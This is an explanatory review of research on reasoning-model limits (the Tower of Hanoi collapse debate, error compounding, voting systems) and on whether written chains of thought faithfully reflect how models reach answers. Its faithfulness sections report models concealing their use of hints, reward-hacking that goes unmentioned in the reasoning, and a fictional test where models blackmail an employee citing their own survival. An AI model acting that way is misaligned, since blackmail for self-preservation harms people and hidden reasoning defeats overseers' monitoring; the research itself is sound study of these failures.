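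Two other findings drew much of the attention. First, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they started to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Second, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Following an algorithm ought to take less work than finding one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a basic weakness in carrying out logical steps.

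The length of a solution did not predict which puzzles a model could solve. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11, usually going wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

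### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. One complaint was that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take roughly 41,000 tokens, and the solution for thirteen disks would not fit within 64,000. Models had also written that they were stopping early to keep the answer short.

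This could account for failures on the largest puzzles, but the list for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the tests with more than twelve disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. If a model had merely cut its list short, the moves before the cut should have been correct.

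Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen took this as proof that their reasoning was intact, but the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. Shojaee and colleagues give much the same reason for not allowing tools in their tests.

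The algorithm's familiarity is also a problem for their own experiment. If a model has already memorized the algorithm, adding it to the prompt provides no new information and would not be expected to improve accuracy. They therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no meaningful gain.

The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it seems. The pseudocode given to the models is a backtracking search, which tries each legal move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. It doesn't specify which move is right, so a model that follows it still has to search. The experiment therefore didn't isolate the ability to carry out prescribed steps.

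Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on such cases and counted the results as failures. They dropped these cases from the revised version but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two people, a version that can be solved for up to three pairs. The failures at three pairs may therefore have been specific to the models Apple tested.

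Gemini also reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but a puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty. With a boat that large, a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat. This never separates an actor from their agent, and it takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves succeed.

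Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-length explanation on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, then started a new prompt from the position it had reached. Each answer could be short, but Gemini still failed from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies usually followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

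The replication also makes the fall in token use harder to interpret. A run that ends at its first error uses fewer tokens, so the total can fall without any drop in the model's effort. Tokens per request fell as well. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognized the puzzle as too hard, but token counts alone can't establish that.

### Planning, execution and the effect of small errors

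Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that participants in the dispute conflate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) with execution (carrying them out). In their view, the models in the Apple study had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then made mistakes in executing it.

A simple formula relates the accuracy of one step to the length of task a model can finish. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p. If it can't recover from a mistake, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

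pᴴ = s

H · ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, s is 0.5. A model with 99% step accuracy can then manage about 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% can manage about 693. A short test would barely separate these two models, yet one can finish tasks ten times as long as the other. (Time horizons for agents often use the same 50% threshold, but measure length in human working time.)

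Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives the following requirements.

| Disks | Moves | Step accuracy needed for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.983% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99993% |

Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a model that makes a tenth as many errors gains only about three disks.

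Accuracy can therefore collapse even if a model's ability at each step stays the same. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. This roughly resembles the Apple results, but Claude was nearly perfect at five disks and sometimes made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

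Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens causes the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them more chances to pick a bad one. When they turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the collapse came slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model's most likely token can also be wrong, so errors may still build up over a long solution.

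The distinction between planning and execution works better for the Tower of Hanoi than for River Crossing. A model that goes wrong on the fourth of 11 crossings has had little chance to accumulate small errors, and most of the problem is choosing who should cross. The mistake looks more like poor planning or a failure to apply the rules about who may be together.

### Testing the formula with a running sum

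The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. To see how models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words is 57.

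Open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The models were close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the difficulty came from keeping a total up to date while also looking up numbers.

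Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stayed constant by scoring each update separately. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on, so a formula that assumes accuracy will stay at the level of the first few steps will overestimate how long a model can keep going.

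The decline could have come from the growing length of the text alone. To separate that from the effect of the model's own mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record of its earlier answers. In some runs they made every answer correct, and in others they inserted a chosen proportion of errors. They then compared accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect record, and all the non-reasoning models got worse as the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its own earlier ones. They attribute this to language models learning to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, since another error is what best fits a text full of errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3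 and Kimi K2 handled 100 turns almost perfectly when the record was correct, but they were still prone to self-conditioning.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Another is that the software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the record, so each turn starts afresh. Gemma 3 models asked to think step by step were still affected by earlier errors, though that experiment was harder to control because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning to go with the altered answers.

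The running-sum task is a weaker test of self-correction, because a run counts as failed from its first wrong total. In a separate trial, the researchers told models to recheck their earlier totals at each turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the available text length. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. On tasks where a model can notice and undo a mistake, the formula would underestimate how far the model can get.

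The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested could handle more than about six. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. If GPT-5 were equally reliable at moving disks, it would solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time, but a disk move may well be harder than an addition.

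In theory, a transformer could learn to do addition in a single forward pass, because the numbers can be added in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is thought to require sequential work. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did substantially better with it.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents doing more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar. Those judgments are subjective because it is often unclear which steps in such tasks were wrong.

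### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would have essentially no chance of doing this alone, so the success is mostly due to MAKER, the system around the model.

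MAKER split the puzzle into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. Every prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. The prompts therefore never contained a growing record of the model's own answers.

The software called the model several times for each move and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of any other. The effect of this rule is easiest to see in terms of odds. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the odds that the right answer wins by k votes are:

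(p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1

With p = 0.999, the odds that a single vote is correct are 999 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 999³, or about a billion to one. At those odds, a model would complete a million moves without an error about 99.9% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, meaning the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move.

To make repeated mistakes less likely, the system also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them had little effect on average accuracy. It did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

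The model only applied a given rule to one position at a time. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. The result is good evidence that a long task can succeed when each step is easy and mistakes are rare and independent. It has little bearing on whether a model could work out the strategy or keep track of a long solution by itself.

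Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same approach breaks down on a much shorter puzzle, Checker Jumping. Unlike the Apple researchers, they supplied a strategy that identifies a correct move at every point. With one move per call and voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers of each colour, but 16% of the time with 12, which takes only 168 moves.

On most moves o4-mini was almost always right, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes those cases worse. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong votes all agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result to about 23%.

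In the wrong answers, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. It left out a letter when copying a long row of identical red checkers, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol, and numbering the checkers might help, though the researchers didn't test this. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves. So execution failures can come from the notation as well as the procedure.

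Their solution, whenever the votes for a move were split, was to have the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then combine the predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers of each colour from 16% to 56%. GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 of each colour, which take 323 moves, 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 was also more likely to get the later moves in a sequence right if it got the first one right, which is a helpful effect of self-conditioning.

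### Results from newer models

The collapse points in the Apple study are for models from early 2025, and later results are mixed. One of the more favourable comes from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which found that Gemini 3 Pro kept performing well on block-stacking puzzles, even on a disguised version of the task. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, whereas Apple reported falling token use.

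On the other side, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy still collapses as problems grow, based on tests of models including GPT-5 Pro on nine adjustable puzzles. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a collapse in two frontier models on problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Letting the models write and run code largely prevented it. But the computer then carries out the long sequence of steps, so success with code doesn't show that the model could carry them out itself.

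In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and reflected a quirk in how older models were trained. He said that GPT-5.5 and later models no longer have the problem, and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. The article gives no test data for his claim about these newer models, and the newest models named in the puzzle studies above, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than GPT-5.5.

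Kambhampati offered a different interpretation in the same article. He suggested that Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit up to which their training lets them follow steps, and that newer models have pushed this limit further without necessarily learning the underlying algorithm. A newer model that solved ten disks would fit both accounts. Measuring its error rate on each move as the puzzle grows, with no tools and with a strategy in the prompt, would be more informative. If training sets the limit, errors should rise sharply beyond a certain size, even on moves no harder than the earlier ones.

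## Testing whether the written chain of thought produces the answer

Reading a reasoning model's written working shows how it solved a problem only if the text describes what the model did. A model can also write a fluent explanation for an answer it reached some other way. To test for this, researchers plant cues in questions, edit the text, or have the model regenerate parts of it, and see whether the answer changes.

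### Validity, faithfulness and dependence

A chain of thought is valid if its steps are true and follow from one another. It is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. The answer depends on it if changing the text would change the answer. Papers often use "faithful" for both of the last two properties, but a chain of thought can have some of these three properties without the others, as the Tesla question shows.

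| What the model does | Valid? | Faithful? | Does the answer depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that Tesla died at 86, then uses the written 86 to find radon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers "radon" from training, then writes the same steps | Yes | No | No |
| Works out 86 and radon internally, then writes the same steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misremembers the age as 79, writes it, and uses it to find gold | No | Yes | Yes |
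| Reads a hint that the answer is gold, writes that Tesla died at 79 without mentioning the hint, and uses the 79 to find gold | No | No | Yes |

The models in the second and third rows write the same text, and deleting it would leave both answers unchanged. They differ only in their internal computation, so a test that edits the text can't distinguish them.

### Hint tests

A hint test adds a cue to a question and checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and other biasing cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned using the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

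Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then:

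(influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

The rate was 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Young also scored the same answers with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models for the cases the search missed. The table shows both scores for the five kinds of hint that add text to the question.

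| Hint that the answer is B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the chain of thought relied on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the opinion, writes that it will check for itself, and then argues for B would pass the keyword search but might fail Claude's evaluation.

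In some of the unacknowledged cases, the hint may not have caused the model to change its answer. Young ran each version of a question once, and the weakest model got only about half of the hardest questions right. A model that is this unsure could switch to the hinted option by chance, and the switch would count as unfaithful. Chance switches would distort the score most for hints that changed few answers. Of the five hints, the earlier-conversation hint changed the fewest answers, and it also has the lowest score.

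The rates are also hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its 2025 score. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a different judge, and possible updates to the model. Ranking the hints by how often models acknowledged them is more informative. Models acknowledged using a stolen answer key far more often than they acknowledged agreeing with an answer they had supposedly given earlier.

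It also matters whether a person reads the chain of thought or the final response. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the hint again.

Training may make such omissions more common. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This kind of training typically rewards the answer regardless of the preceding text. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts it gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

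### What an unmentioned hint does to the text

If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its chain of thought is incomplete. The chain of thought may still have affected the answer, because the hint could have worked by changing what the model wrote.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by moving a model's reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of that chain of thought, and had the model finish the response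 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more of the text they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. So the hint's bias reached the answer through the text, as in the last row of the Tesla table.

The transplant is better evidence that the text affects the answer than that the hint shaped every sentence, because any chain of thought that argues for B will push a model towards B. A separate comparison supports the claim about the hint. The word "Wait", which often marks a model going back over its work, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it checks them, though each sentence still looks reasonable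 by itself.

A chain of thought can leave out other influences on the answer besides hints. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched off internal features in five open models and found that some features with a strong effect on the answer did not correspond to anything in the written text.

### Truncating, corrupting and paraphrasing

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought, researchers change the chain and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made four kinds of change to chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged about four sentences.

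- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the answer is already settled after the first sentence, the rest did not change it.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and, since that wasn't an option, chose 4.67%.
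- They had another model reword the text. If the original wording contained a private code, rewording should destroy it and accuracy should fall.
- They replaced the text with dots, which give the model more tokens to compute over but no content.

Rewording the chain of thought made almost no difference, and replacing it with dots didn't help. Results on the other two tests varied widely across question sets. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions.

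On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter model's. These tests measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, though Lanham and colleagues concluded from them that larger models write less faithful reasoning. A large model that can add two numbers in one pass doesn't need to write out the sum, but the sum it writes may still match what it did internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the internal process.

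### How difficulty changes the result

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied this variation between tasks more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. On some questions they changed a number, and on others they inserted a confident false statement, such as a claim that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus.

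The model could then ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer on school arithmetic (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
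| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on tasks where the model was less accurate to begin with. The pattern also held within MMLU, where the question format stays the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. DeepSeek's distilled model followed far fewer errors overall, which Jia and Mu attribute to reinforcement learning that taught it to check its work.

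The comparison between datasets is confounded because the arithmetic problems had altered numbers and the others had false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, so the type of error doesn't explain the low figure on that dataset. On a harder arithmetic task, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and false statements 18.6% of the time.

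In a regression on all the results, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These shares understate how much the type of error can matter, since it made a difference of 46 percentage points on the harder arithmetic task. This is presumably because a wrong number is used directly in the next sum, while a false statement about the answer is easier to ignore.

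The size of the difficulty effect is less certain than its direction. Two people relabelled a random sample and found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations had followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The scoring software had misread some answers that were words or letters. The human labels gave 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order stayed the same. Any disturbance might also cause a model to get a hard question wrong, even if it doesn't adopt the inserted error. But Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words than correct ones did.

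They call the text "decorative" on easy tasks because Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors in GSM8K. This shows that the model didn't depend on one step, but not that it could do without the text. For example, suppose the corrupted text for Leah's chocolates reads "32 + 42 = 79" and the model then writes "74 − 35 = 39". It has ignored the corrupted line, but it may still be using the 74 it has just written.

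### Aiming a change at a known answer

A changed answer can be hard to interpret, since corrupting the text may simply confuse the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a test in which each change should produce one particular answer. They gave models lists of facts about made-up names, so that nothing from training could help. A simplified version looks like this:

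- The tutor of Dax is Wug.
- The neighbour of Wug is Fep.
- The neighbour of Blick is Zorp.

A model asked for the neighbour of Dax's tutor should write "Step 1: Wug", "Step 2: Fep" and answer Fep. The researchers also run the model on a version in which Dax's tutor is Blick, and record its activations where it writes "Blick". They then replace the activations at "Wug" in the original run with the recorded ones. The text still reads "Wug", but if the model uses the content of its first step, it should now answer Zorp, who is Blick's neighbour. The actual problems had two to six steps.

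For Qwen3 4B, replacing the activations at the eighth of 36 layers produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. The same activations inserted at a random position did so 11.3% of the time, and inserting them after the model had answered never did. So most of the written steps affected the answer through their specific content.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then ran an ordinary editing test on the same problems, replacing "Wug" with "Blick" in the text and letting the model continue. The model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that editing tests overstate how much models rely on their written steps, by about 11 percentage points on average and 20 on two-step problems.

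This conclusion assumes that the activation test is the correct measure, but that test probably misses some real dependence. The first seven layers still hold the original word, and later tokens can attend to it there. Even when the researchers replaced the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. An incomplete intervention may therefore explain part of the gap between the two tests.

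This problem affects the comparison between models less. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B's success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu found a different pattern, in which harder tasks made models more dependent on the text, but the two studies measure different things. An error can lead to a wrong answer in many ways, but a model will arrive at Zorp only if it carries out all the remaining lookups correctly. A weak model that loses its place after the change would therefore count as dependent in Jia and Mu's study but not in the Qwen3 one.

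### Resampling one sentence at a time

Edited text has another drawback, which is that the model would not have written it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead had a model rewrite its own chain of thought from a chosen point. To measure the effect of a sentence S, they ran the model to the end 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote something new. They kept the new versions whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, and compared the two sets of answers:

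importance(S) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is how often the model gives answer a without S, q(a) is how often it does with S, and the sum covers all answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when S doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time without S and 80% with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83.

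In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the five base-16 digits convert to four binary digits each, 20 in total, and the leading zero of the first 6 (0110) doesn't count. The model was at first likely to answer 20. In the 13th sentence of its reasoning, it switched to converting the number to decimal, and from then on it was far more likely to answer 19. Cutting the reasoning off at that sentence and making the model answer immediately would have missed this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

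Across 20 chains of thought, sentences that made plans or went back over earlier work had more effect than sentences that calculated. The calculations may still be necessary, but resampling them changes little. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, for example, it does much the same sum in nearly every run. Resampling finds the points where a chain of thought could have gone another way. The evidence comes from ten mathematics problems and mainly one 14-billion-parameter model, and Bogdan and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

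Macar and colleagues later used resampling to study decisions. In one fictional scenario, a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal an affair, and many chains of thought contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". To test whether this stated motive affected the choice, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, because models often repeat an idea after a researcher removes it. Without any mention of self-preservation, the four models tested chose blackmail about as often as before. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect on the choice.

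The same study also compared two ways of adding a thought that might discourage blackmail, such as a doubt about the plan. Sentences written by hand or copied from another chain of thought had almost no effect, and the models often ignored them and returned to their plan. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely.

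Editing tests may overstate how much a model depends on its chain of thought in lookup problems, where a changed name determines the next step, and understate it in decisions, where the model can read an inserted doubt and continue despite it. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its chain of thought.

### Training on irrelevant text

Some experiments suggest that the content of the text hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each path in the training data came after a trace, a record of how the search algorithm A* would explore the maze. A* repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Every entry in a trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether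 the model's own traces are valid.

The researchers then shuffled the traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. The table shows how often models trained on 500,000 examples found a correct path.

| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
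| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, yet it did at least as well as the model trained on correct traces. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave broadly similar results. *Position* (2025) suggests that the traces may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit.

This is strong evidence that a trace can improve accuracy without describing the problem. It doesn't show that the model trained on correct traces ignored them, because the comparison is between models with different training. Another of the group's results suggests that models do use correct traces. Shuffling only a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share approached 100%. If a model made no use of correct traces, shuffling a few of them should do little harm, though a mixture may also just be harder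 to learn.

The same experiments also checked how often correct paths came with valid traces. On mazes of the type used in training, 97.7% did. In a related test with less training data, the share was 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Reinforcement learning on cave-like mazes raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But the checker rejects a trace for a single wrong entry, so an invalid trace may still contain most of a useful search.

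### Dots in place of words

A further test replaces the chain of thought with filler text that has no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers trained for the purpose could solve some problems using strings of dots in place of a chain of thought. This was hard to learn, and dots gave no benefit on the longer problems when the training data mixed them with chains of thought fitted to each problem.

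Lanham and colleagues found no gain from filler dots in 2023, but some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, gain from them without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letter positions. A string of counting numbers raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on adding two remembered facts. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where the model can use the extra positions to work on the question.

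These gains show that a model can do useful computation that its text doesn't reveal. The gains are modest, though, and Kimi K2 still got most of the additions wrong. Dots also can't replace words on problems that need many steps in sequence, because they can't record intermediate results.

### Steps with little effect

The most widely quoted figure about dispensable text, that 30% to 60% of reasoning steps have minimal causal effect, comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much this altered the model's confidence in the answer it had eventually given. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with the earlier numbers changed too, in case the step mattered only when the rest was unreliable. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

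score = ½ ( |a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀| )

The a terms are the confidence with the original and altered step when the earlier text is intact, and the b terms are the corresponding values when it isn't. If altering a step lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 with the earlier text intact and from 0.40 to 0.35 otherwise, the score is 0.125. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6 35B met this definition, as did about 35% in Kimi K2.6 and about 30% in Nemotron 3 Super 120B.

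The method has the same weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in forcing a model to answer early. Near the start of a long solution, a model predicts the final answer poorly whether or not the current step is correct, so the step will score close to zero even if everything later builds on it. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model kept most of its accuracy when given the rest. This shows that a reader of the finished text can do without much of it, but the model may still have needed to write those steps to find the solution. Training a model on shortened texts is a better test of whether it needed them. After such training, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B kept its accuracy of 88% with shorter reasoning. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but its token counts fell from 732 to 488, which is a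 reduction of a third.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and the maze models had about 380 million. In interviews with Quanta Magazine, researchers on both sides of the debate accepted that weaknesses found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones. It isn't clear whether stronger models depend on their written reasoning more or less. A stronger model can do more steps internally, so it should depend less on its text for any given problem. But people also give stronger models harder problems, which may need more sequential steps than fit in a single pass.

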